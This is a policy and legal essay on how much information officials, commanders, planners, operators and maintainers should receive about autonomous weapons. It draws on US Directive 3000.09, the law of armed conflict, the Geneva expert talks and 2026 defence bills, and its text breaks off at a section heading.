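# How much each level of the military chain of command should be told about an autonomous weapon

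## The weapons, the people and the information involved

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further intervention by an operator. Nobody chooses the particular target at the moment of attack, so the people responsible have to exercise their judgment earlier, when they approve the weapon, plan its use or activate it. They rely largely on what other people have told them about how it behaves. Armed forces that buy such weapons therefore have to decide how much to tell each person in the chain of command. An official who approves a weapon for a whole navy needs different facts from a sergeant who launches one from a truck.

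Much of the vocabulary comes from the United States. The Department of Defense's policy document *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines the main types of weapon and replaced the 2012 original. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Any newer edition takes precedence over the 2023 wording.

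### Three types of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the targets, or the specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still perform tasks such as tracking the target, timing the shot and steering through the last seconds of flight by itself. Under the directive, a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. One fielded example of a semi-autonomous weapon is the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that waits in the air for a target and then dives into it). The 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. Human pilots still flew them until the final dive.

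The operator of an autonomous weapon system gives up control before any target has been selected. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Accounts of newer weapons conflict. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, but CSIS states in one passage that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and in another that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

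Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means a person watches the weapon work and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The US directive gives easier treatment to those that defend ships, vehicles and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop" who can step in if something goes wrong. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said the operator makes the final decision on each target. The Altius could therefore work as an operator-supervised weapon, but crews reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one.

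The Altius case matters for disclosure because the weapon's type depends on how a force uses it as well as on what it can do. A commander who knows only the manufacturer's label may be wrong about who will choose the target, and contractors have an incentive to use whatever label wins the contract. Even an accurate label can omit details a commander needs. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. Whoever approved the strike would have wanted to know beforehand what the software would do in that situation.

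### Who decides what, and when

US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this means human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Once those decisions are made, the weapon may operate on its own. In practice, many people make these decisions, some of them years apart and on different continents.

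The officials who approve the weapon come first. In the United States, two under secretaries of defense (for policy and for research and engineering) and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, or being put into operational use, and the under secretary for acquisition then replaces the one for research and engineering. These officials decide whether the force should have the weapon at all, and for which missions, targets and surroundings, but they never see the battlefield where someone will use it. Semi-autonomous weapons, and operator-supervised weapons that defend ships, bases and similar assets against incoming attacks, skip this senior review and go through the ordinary channels for buying arms.

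The higher commander decides whether to use the weapon in a campaign and on what terms. At the top of the American system, this is a combatant commander, who directs US forces in a region or for a particular function. The directive makes this officer responsible for ensuring that the weapon is used only in the ways the senior officials approved.

Planners on the commander's staff turn that decision into an area, a time window and a set of targets. These choices largely determine what an autonomous weapon attacks, whereas an ordinary gun still has to be aimed after they are made. The autonomous weapon may attack anything in the area that fits its target description, so a planner who makes the area two kilometres too wide has in effect added targets.

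Some legal advisers carry out the legal review, which checks whether the state can use a new weapon lawfully. In the United States, a preliminary review takes place before development and a full one before fielding. Other legal advisers serve on a commander's staff and advise on particular operations. They may never have met the reviewers, in which case they depend on what the reviewers wrote down.

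The tactical commander leads the unit that uses the weapon and authorises the attack. According to CSIS, a strike with an ordinary piloted drone in Ukraine involves a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack, so one small drone can occupy three to six people. That commander can see the target on a screen before deciding, but an officer who launches a Harpy decides before there is a target to see and has to rely on knowing what the drone will do when it finds one.

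The operator activates the weapon, watches it if there is a working link, and deactivates it. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon also chooses the target, while the operator of a supervised one has to notice, perhaps within seconds, that something is going wrong and stop the weapon.

The last person in the chain is the maintainer, who looks after the sensors, loads the software and judges whether each weapon is fit for use. The directive assigns maintainers no duties of their own, but they belong in the chain because a drone with the wrong software version may not behave as everyone above them has learned to expect.

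### Four kinds of information

What these people might learn about a weapon falls into four kinds. The table illustrates them with an invented drone that hunts radars.

| Kind of information | What it covers | For the invented drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating limits | The places, times, targets and conditions for which the force has tested and approved the weapon | Open desert, flights of up to two hours, two named types of radar |
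| Measured performance | How often the weapon succeeded and failed in tests, and under what conditions | It hit the right radar in 46 of 50 trials |
| Internal workings | The sensors, software, training data and decision rules that produce its behaviour | Its library of radar signals, and its rule for choosing when two signals match |
| Live status | What the weapon reports about itself and its targets while in use | Position, remaining fuel, whether it has found a signal |

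A measured success rate means little without the test conditions. Suppose that a second transmitter was switched on near the target in five of the 50 trials, and that three of the four misses happened in those five. The overall success rate is 92 per cent, but it is about 98 per cent when the radar is alone (44 of 45) and 40 per cent when a second transmitter is nearby (two of five). Commanders should also know that five trials are too few to establish that last figure with any confidence. The 92 per cent figure is accurate, but on its own it would mislead a commander about to attack near a busy airfield, where other transmitters are likely to be operating.

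The first three kinds of information exist before anyone launches the weapon, and people get them from manuals, briefings and training. Live status exists only during use and reaches the operator through the human–machine interface, the screens and controls that connect the operator to the weapon. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes three practical ways to control such a weapon: limits on the weapon itself, such as the type of target; limits on where people use it; and interaction with it during use. Information about operating limits covers the first two, and the third depends on live status. Puscas considers the interface most important when the other controls falter or when events on the ground overturn the plan. When a weapon is beyond radio range, its users receive no live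 status and rely on what they learned before launch.

### Predictability, understandability and explainability

Writers on military AI often ask that a weapon be predictable, understandable and explainable, and sometimes treat the words as synonyms. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) writes that AI should do what people expect (predictability) and for intelligible reasons (understandability). An example from *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan's (2025) paper on transparency in military AI, helps to distinguish all three terms. In her example, a force moves an AI reconnaissance system to a desert after the system has performed well in Ukraine. Suppose the system marks enemy vehicles in camera images and a weapon attacks what it marks.

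Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the system will do in given conditions. It drops when the system moves from Ukraine to the desert, even though the software is unchanged, because users have test results and experience only for Ukraine. Marijan therefore favours recertifying a system before a force uses it outside the setting in which it was tested.

Understandability is how well a person with particular training can grasp what the system does and why. An operator who has learned that the software was trained on pictures of fields and tree lines can see why sand might cause errors, but a colleague who has learned only which buttons to press cannot. Holland Michel prefers this word to "explainability" because, in Marijan's account, it covers a person's capacity to understand as well as the technical side.

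Explainability is how well people can explain why a system produced a particular output, usually afterwards. If the system marks a water tank as a missile launcher, an investigator will want to know what in the image caused the error. Many such systems use deep neural networks, whose calculations are too complex for people to follow. Engineers can build a simpler model that imitates the first and use it to explain the output, but Marijan warns that this explanation is an approximation and may capture only part of what the original model did.

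A system can be predictable in some respect without being explainable, or the reverse. A unit may know from experience that its system fails at dusk, while nobody can say why. A week after an operation in the desert, an engineer may be able to explain every error, which helps an inquiry but comes too late for the commander. How much predictability and explainability a commander needs is disputed.

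### Telling insiders and telling outsiders

Marijan distinguishes "internal transparency", which is what a military's own operators and fighters can know about how a system works, from "external transparency", a broader openness that extends to other governments and even allies. A force can brief its crews thoroughly without publishing anything. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US-led text of 2023 that 54 states had endorsed when Marijan wrote, is a public document that aims at internal transparency. It calls for data sources, design procedures and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can examine and audit.

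Marijan expects armed forces to accept internal transparency more readily than external transparency, though she also expects them to be content with giving operators a general understanding of the weapon. The two kinds of transparency overlap in places. In 2015 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute proposed that states tell one another about their procedures for deploying weapons and the degree of human control over them, which would show outsiders some of what insiders know. How much to tell each rank is a question of internal transparency, and the answer need not be the same for every rank, since secrecy rules can keep an operator from seeing what an approving official has read in full.

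### Too little and too much

If a commander in the desert has not been told that the weapon was tested only in Ukraine, she cannot judge how likely it is to mistake a civilian lorry for a military one, and she may sign the order in good faith without knowing that risk.

Giving people all the information about a weapon creates problems of its own. Puscas considers displays that show operators part of an AI system's reasoning worthwhile, but finds that they complicate the operator's work in ways that can weaken human control. Several of her examples come from the car industry, so the evidence on weapons is partly indirect. She also identifies trusting a system too much or too little as persistent risks, and a long technical briefing can lead to either.

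Marijan writes that too much openness about how a system works may show an adversary how to corrupt its data or interfere with its operation. She is writing about disclosure between states, but a manual captured from a forward unit would help an adversary in the same way. The units most exposed to capture are often the ones whose commanders have to decide whether to attack.

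## What the law expects each person to know

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no rule on how much to tell each rank about a weapon. But it does require people to make certain judgments before and during an attack, and with an autonomous weapon they need certain facts to make them. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but supports many of its provisions, according to *Command Responsibility* (Miller 2021), in which an American military lawyer tries to work out what control over autonomous weapons requires.

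### Distinction

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to attack only the military ones. An autonomous weapon makes this distinction in software, so the tactical commander who authorises the attack needs to know how accurate the software is. Miller singles out how reliably the weapon identifies military targets and its tested false-positive rate, meaning how often it mistakes a civilian object for a military one. Only testers can supply these figures, because no unit could work them out in the field.

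Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires. The legal reviewer must decide whether a weapon has this flaw in all circumstances. In Miller's view, false positives make a weapon inherently indiscriminate only if they are so frequent that commanders could not direct it at a military target under any battlefield conditions. A weapon with fewer false positives may pass review, but its false-positive rate still limits where a commander can lawfully use it, so the commander needs to know that rate as much as the reviewer did.

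### Proportionality

Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 assigns this judgment to those who plan or decide upon the attack, so it falls to the commander and her planners.

To estimate how many civilian vehicles a weapon will wrongly mark as targets, a commander needs to know how much civilian traffic is in the area as well as the error rate in the test report. Suppose an anti-tank drone wrongly marks 1 per cent of the civilian lorries it sees, and a commander wants to send several of them against ten tanks. If 20 lorries are using a desert track, the expected number of wrongly marked lorries is 0.2. On a main road with 1,000 lorries it is ten, as many as there are tanks. The testers know the error rate and the intelligence staff know the traffic, so somebody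 has to combine the two figures before the launch.

The commander also needs to know how many attacks the weapon can make and how long it will keep searching. A pilot can weigh the danger to civilians separately for each target, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to make one judgment that covers all the attacks it might make in the area and time she has set.

### Precautions in attack

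Article 57 gives different duties to different people. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When the weapon will find its own target, they have to do much of this in advance, by checking what else in the area the weapon could mistake for a military target. A planner therefore needs to know something about how the weapon works internally, such as which features of a vehicle it looks for, but doesn't need to know the code.

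Commanders must also choose the means of attack that best avoids harm to civilians. Miller imagines a commander deciding between autonomous anti-tank weapons and Apache helicopters. The helicopters may pose less risk to civilians, but she may want to keep them for the towns, where pilots are better than the autonomous weapons at telling fighters from residents. To choose, she needs performance figures for both, measured in comparable conditions.

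Article 57(2)(b) requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. With a supervised weapon, this duty falls largely on the operator, who can carry it out only with adequate live status information and a control that stops the weapon in time. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, adds that testers should assess whether the system reliably alerts the operator when it is not working as designed, whether from a manufacturing fault, corrupted software or an enemy hack.

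If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer stop the weapon. Miller thinks the commander should decide beforehand whether the weapon should then keep attacking or stop. If the weapon cannot accept such an instruction, the commander has to plan as though nobody were supervising it. The commander must therefore know before launch what the weapon does after losing its link, even if the operator is the one who will see the link fail.

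In Miller's tank example, a commander needs to know the weapon's false-positive rate from testing to tell which precautions the law requires of her. If the rate is far lower than a human's, she may need few restrictions, and choosing the weapon may itself count as a precaution. If the rate is slightly higher than a human's, she can confine the weapon to roads far from towns, at hours with little traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to the towns, she may have to mark hospitals and crowded districts as areas where it must not fire. If the weapon cannot distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles in a city, she needs a person to supervise it or choose the targets.

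### Command responsibility

Commanders also answer for the people under them. Article 87 of the Protocol requires states to make commanders prevent breaches of the law by their forces, suppress and report any that occur, and ensure that their subordinates know their legal obligations. Under Article 86(2), a superior is not absolved of a subordinate's breach if the superior knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it.

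The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, has a wider test for military commanders. Under Article 28, a commander is criminally responsible if she knew or "should have known" that forces under her effective control were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. For civilian superiors, the prosecution has to meet a higher standard by proving that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Civilian officials who approve a weapon would probably benefit from that higher standard, if they had enough control over the forces for the article to apply to them.

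Miller uses these rules to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that many states want in a treaty and that the US delegation in Geneva has criticised as ambiguous. Commanders have never controlled every pull of the trigger, and the law judges them on their control of the whole operation. Miller therefore defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. The designers of an autonomous weapon must make it possible for commanders to understand its capabilities and limitations and convey them to their forces, to limit at least the time and place of its use, and to investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. The first and third requirements concern information, and the first obliges commanders to pass on what they know.

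A weakness of the model is that Articles 86 and 28 concern breaches and crimes committed by subordinates, and a drone that mistakes a lorry for a tank is not a subordinate and commits no crime. If the operator followed orders and had no reason to expect the error, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Miller does not address this problem when he writes that a commander may be criminally liable for failing to prevent a weapon's inappropriate use of force.

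Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) are more doubtful. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), they find it hard to say when a commander would be responsible for a war crime involving such a weapon. Lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and failure to take precautions is not in itself an international crime. So Miller's model is a better guide to what a commander ought to know than to what a court would convict her for.

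### When the commander did not know

The invented radar-hunting drone from the previous section missed in three of the five trials in which a second transmitter was on nearby. Suppose a commander launches it near a busy airfield and it destroys a civilian air-traffic radar, killing the technicians inside.

If headquarters gave her only the overall success rate of 92 per cent and she had no reason to doubt it, she would probably not be criminally liable. Miller compares such cases to one in which a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault and the commander and pilot had reasonably relied on the guidance. Miller thinks a higher commander who passed on an inaccurate assessment could instead face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly. The state gains little by not telling her, because it can be responsible for the conduct of any of its agents, as Bo and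 colleagues explain, including those who knew about the five trials and kept quiet.

Miller argues that a failure can be truly unforeseeable only the first time, but this holds only if other units learn of it. If the first unit to hit a civilian radar reports nothing, the second unit's commander will be just as surprised. Miller's remedy is the duty to investigate and report, and he expects investigations to fall to a high level of command with access to technical experts. The findings then have to go back down to every unit that has the drone.

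In another version, the commander noticed that the 92 per cent figure came without any test conditions and decided not to ask about them, because an answer might delay the strike. Miller holds that commanders must seek reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. This commander's decision would be hard to defend under the Rome Statute's wording. Article 86(2) is more favourable to her because it concerns information she already had, although a percentage without test conditions, for a weapon about to fly near an airfield, might count as a warning.

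War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, so a commander who has read the full trial report is easier to convict than one who has not. Without a duty to ask, an officer worried about prosecution would have an incentive to read as little as possible.

Or suppose she did ask, and headquarters refused because she lacked the clearance. No treaty article addresses this case. It is hard to argue that she should have known a fact her superiors withheld, but she did know that something was missing, and Article 57 still applies to her decision. She could use another weapon, wait until the airfield is closed, or decline to authorise the attack. If she goes ahead, the refusal alone does not show that she took every feasible precaution. Headquarters is more legally exposed than in the first version, because it held the fact and knew she wanted it.

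Headquarters could have avoided most of the trouble by ordering units, without revealing why, not to use the drone within a stated distance of another transmitter. The order would have protected the technicians, but it would not have helped the commander judge a situation its drafters hadn't thought of.

### How the legal review reaches the commander

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers can therefore approve a weapon for use only in certain circumstances. According to Miller, they need evidence from tests of the weapon's accuracy, reliability and foreseeable effects when people use it for its intended purpose.

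Boothby explains that a reviewer considers the circumstances in which the force intends to use the weapon and need not consider others. If the plans change, the force needs further legal advice, as it may after a software change. A favourable review of the radar drone for open desert would not settle whether anyone may lawfully launch it beside an airfield, but a commander who has heard only that "legal has cleared it" could easily think it did.

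Article 36 doesn't require anyone to tell the commander about the reviewer's conditions. Boothby mentions that states usually pass them on in a concept of use or similar document, issued to their armed forces, to the commanders who will use the weapon and to units. Article 82 also helps, by requiring states to have legal advisers available to commanders. If both work, the conditions go into the concept of use, a staff legal adviser explains how they apply to the operation, and the commander puts them into her orders. The conditions must be specific enough for the people who receive those orders to apply. A lieutenant can apply "not within five kilometres of another active transmitter" but not "subject to the electromagnetic environment".

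Networked weapons make it harder to say what an Article 36 review covers. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari describes a network in which one sensor spots a possible target, software elsewhere processes the data and a weapon somewhere else fires. Each part's role can change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the autonomous weapon. Sari thinks that, under the definition government experts adopted in 2026, a sensor might require review simply because it may supply data to such a weapon. The commander has a related problem, since she can be thoroughly briefed on the missile and still not know how good the distant sensor is.

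### May a commander trust the weapon she is issued?

On the traditional view, states should not acquire unlawful weapons, so commanders can be confident that the weapons they receive are lawful. In the Lieber Institute article, Boothby extends this to AI whose workings nobody can fully explain, so that a commander may assume she can lawfully use the system within any limits set in the weapon review or the concept of use. This division of labour is sensible because a major in the field cannot repeat years of testing.

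However, the presumption covers only whether the state may have the weapon. Article 57 still requires the commander to decide whether a particular attack in a particular place is lawful. She can't do that without knowing the limits, so a state that wants her to rely on the presumption has to tell her what they are.

The opposing view is that an opaque weapon is itself unlawful. Boothby sets out the reasoning without adopting it. A system may give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce a disastrous error. If nobody can explain how the system reaches its outputs, one might doubt that anyone can call its attacks discriminating under Article 51(4). On this view, no briefing could solve the problem, because nobody in the chain of command would have the missing knowledge.

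Boothby replies partly on practical grounds, arguing that some of these functions already exist in weapons and that a state fighting for survival is unlikely to give them up because of a contested reading of the law. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests that they set different thresholds for different uses, perhaps demanding complete confidence for a decision about nuclear weapons. He concedes that human error differs in an important way, because investigators can usually find out why a person went wrong and learn from it, which may be impossible with AI. Miller similarly argues that if an investigation cannot explain an unforeseen action, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

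The International Committee of the Red Cross called in August 2026 for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, according to *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in The Citizen. An opaque weapon could in principle be predictable if testers had tried it thoroughly in a narrow set of conditions and commanders used it only in those conditions. A commander who knows that weapon's operating limits and test results has most of what she needs, even if the workings of its software remain hidden. The same facts would be of little use for an unpredictable weapon, because she could not tell from them what it would do next.

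Bo and colleagues at SIPRI regard the law as unsettled. Many people develop and use an autonomous weapon, and states have not agreed how to divide the legal duties among them or when the commander bears them all. The researchers therefore want states to work out "who should do what, when and where", and to specify the intent, knowledge and care they expect from each person. That seems right, and a state can begin before the others do. Until it decides who must judge the risk to civilians near an airfield, it has no sound basis for deciding who should see the results of those five trials.

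### The Geneva text

States have discussed these weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts negotiated the elements of a possible agreement. The 18 December 2025 version of its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It also calls on states to ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control those effects.

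The draft addresses information most directly in a list of measures for states to take before deployment and throughout the weapon's life. States should use realistic testing, along with guidance, training and instructions for the chain of command and operators, to make sure that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. A later passage calls for understandable human–machine interfaces and for training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected conditions. The draft does not distinguish between ranks, so a general and a drone operator appear to need the same understanding.

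These training measures are recommendations, because the draft lists them as things states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked in *Box IV* (2026) for the phrase about legal obligations to be deleted, because it wanted a binding treaty.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after late changes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it a few days later at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's review conference. He described measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood", but he did not say who must be able to understand them.

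Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version, and blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. None of the four words appears in the December draft, so negotiators presumably added them during 2026. Requiring explainability would have strengthened a commander's case for asking why a weapon behaves as it does. Türkiye also said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it understands the text's references to control and human judgment to create no new legal standards.

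The review conference ended in November without the 128 states parties agreeing on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Without a new binding agreement, what a commander must know about an autonomous weapon still depends on the older treaties and on each state's own policy.

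## What military policies say about who must understand the weapon

Military policies on this subject go further than the law. The American policy, Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed and assigns duties to particular offices. The United Kingdom, NATO and the states that endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration have adopted shorter principles that cover military AI in general. They all call for people to understand the technology, but they mostly don't specify who must understand it or how well.

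### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive calls for the technology in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the sources of its data, to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that relevant personnel must be able to explain the technology themselves, rather than have someone explain it to them.

The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "state transition matrix", but not "relevant personnel". An engineer who maintains the hypothetical radar-hunting drone's signal library can probably explain the rule the drone uses to choose when two signals match. If only engineers count as relevant, the force meets the requirement even though the sergeant who launches the drone has never heard of the rule.

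The requirement also varies with the danger. The design must suit the possible consequences of attacking the wrong target or of an outsider interfering with the weapon. A drone that could hit an airliner should therefore be more open to inspection than one that can only disable a parked truck, though the directive provides no scale for deciding how much more.

The rules for the operator's screens and controls are more specific. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they perform and which the weapon performs. It must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are meant to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, but an interface could meet all three without showing why the weapon chose a target or how often it chose wrongly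 in tests.

Operators also need to know some facts before launch because a display would show them too late. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended period and area must either end the attack or get more input from the operator. Operators can't plan for this unless they know which of the two a particular weapon will do, especially if it is about to fly out of radio range.

The directive comes closest to a rule on what each rank must know in its list of responsibilities. The military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must establish and periodically review training, doctrine and tactics so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy. This understanding must cover realistic conditions, including what an adversary might do.

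For the radar drone, that language plausibly covers the five trials with a second transmitter nearby, because an enemy could switch one on as a decoy. But a training course might arguably comply by warning that "accuracy may fall when several transmitters are active". That warning is much less useful to a commander than knowing that the drone hit the right radar in two of the five trials.

The directive is stricter about operators than about commanders. The services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. The under secretary for research and engineering maintains a certification process for the people who test the weapons. The directive doesn't require anyone to certify that a commander understands the weapon, although the commander may decide whether to launch it.

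Combatant commanders, at the top, must use each weapon consistently with its design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine and approval, and fit it into their mission planning. They can hardly do this without knowing what the testers found, yet the directive doesn't make anyone responsible for sending them the test reports. They will presumably learn most of the findings from doctrine written by others. The directive covers planners and staff lawyers only indirectly, by making the under secretary for personnel responsible for policy on training military units and staffs.

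Before a weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, the approving officials must check that adequate training and doctrine exist and that operators and commanders use them to understand the system. Weapons exempt from senior review don't get this check, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for the others in cases of urgent military need. The services must still train people under a waiver, but the approving officials no longer check that they have.

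The directive's definition of "failure" includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so misunderstanding the weapon also counts as a failure. The services must design weapons to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. If an operator stops a drone too late because she misread its display, the services should examine the display and the training as well as her actions.

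The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in February 2020. One requires AI to be "traceable", meaning that relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. Its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be open to audit. This principle covers what people know about the weapon, not just its design, which is the subject of the wording on "explainable" technology. But it depends on two undefined words, "relevant" and "appropriate".

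The directive covers only weapons, so it probably excludes much of the software that merely recommends targets, even when a commander relies on it as heavily as on the weapon's own sensor. CSIS wants to close this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

### The overdue revision

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued in June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Searches in early December found no new edition, so the 2023 passages on operators and commanders appear to be the latest public wording.

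The administration's stated reason for yearly reviews is "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The memorandum also aims more broadly to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the reviews should ensure autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That goal is worthwhile, but a commander can still misunderstand what she has ordered a weapon to do, even if it carries out her order exactly.

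A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps combat veteran, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubted that anyone could analyse the risks properly in 90 days and argued that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He warned that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, and that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. He asked how the Pentagon would offset any change that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

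Gallego's only question about briefings in the letter was whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons in their territory, and how regularly. He did not ask what American operators and commanders would learn, but his worry about testing affects what they could be told. If testers under time pressure drop the trials with a second transmitter, nobody will have those results to pass on.

Hegseth's office had not replied by the following week, when Gallego spoke to the news outlet NOTUS. An unnamed defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use.

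The first statement is hard to reconcile with a directive that provides for autonomous weapons. An operator who took it literally might wait for an approval request that never comes. The second is consistent with the law described earlier and strengthens the case for telling operators and commanders more, since they will have to answer for what the weapon does.

Michael Horowitz, who was assigned to update the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022, was less alarmed than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. But he thought Congress could help by writing into law the central role of people in decisions to use force.

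### The defence bills

Congress has tried to do something similar through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the directive's existing review process into law and require weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

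Several of its clauses would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision, give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The monitoring data would help an operator during the attack, while the records would mostly help investigators afterwards. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

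Liang sees these clauses as an attempt to spell out the old phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS finds that the bill still doesn't detail what that judgment would look like. Both descriptions seem fair, because the bill lists what the machine must provide but specifies much less about what a person must know before using it. It is also unclear how a drone beyond radio range would send anyone monitoring data.

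The bill would also require the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to ensure that the weapons work as anticipated against realistic opponents. Liang notes that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Even with a legal duty to test, the office could have too few testers to run the trials a commander would want to know about.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the text. Liang traces most of it to a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial portions from another by Senator Mark Kelly. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Kelly's amendment as codifying the 2023 directive and in effect overriding the president's order. If Congress made the review process law, the Pentagon could not remove it just by reissuing the directive. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the whole bill to the Senate. Kelly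 voted against it over other matters, including its cost.

The House Armed Services Committee's version instructed the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the details to the department. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. A motion to bring the Senate bill to the floor had been withdrawn in July.

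On 8 December the House committee released a 4,110-page final text. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the two chambers still appeared to disagree on how to proceed, because the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation. Smith's article, which is mainly about the Space Force, does not mention the autonomy clauses. The June versions show what each committee wanted but cannot be used to predict what will become law.

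Congress and the Pentagon are also considering who should train people to use these weapons. The Senate committee's bill provides for a robotics and autonomous systems command responsible for joint training and doctrine. The Pentagon has meanwhile been planning its own Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command could end up writing much of what other commanders learn about the weapons.

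### British, NATO and international wording

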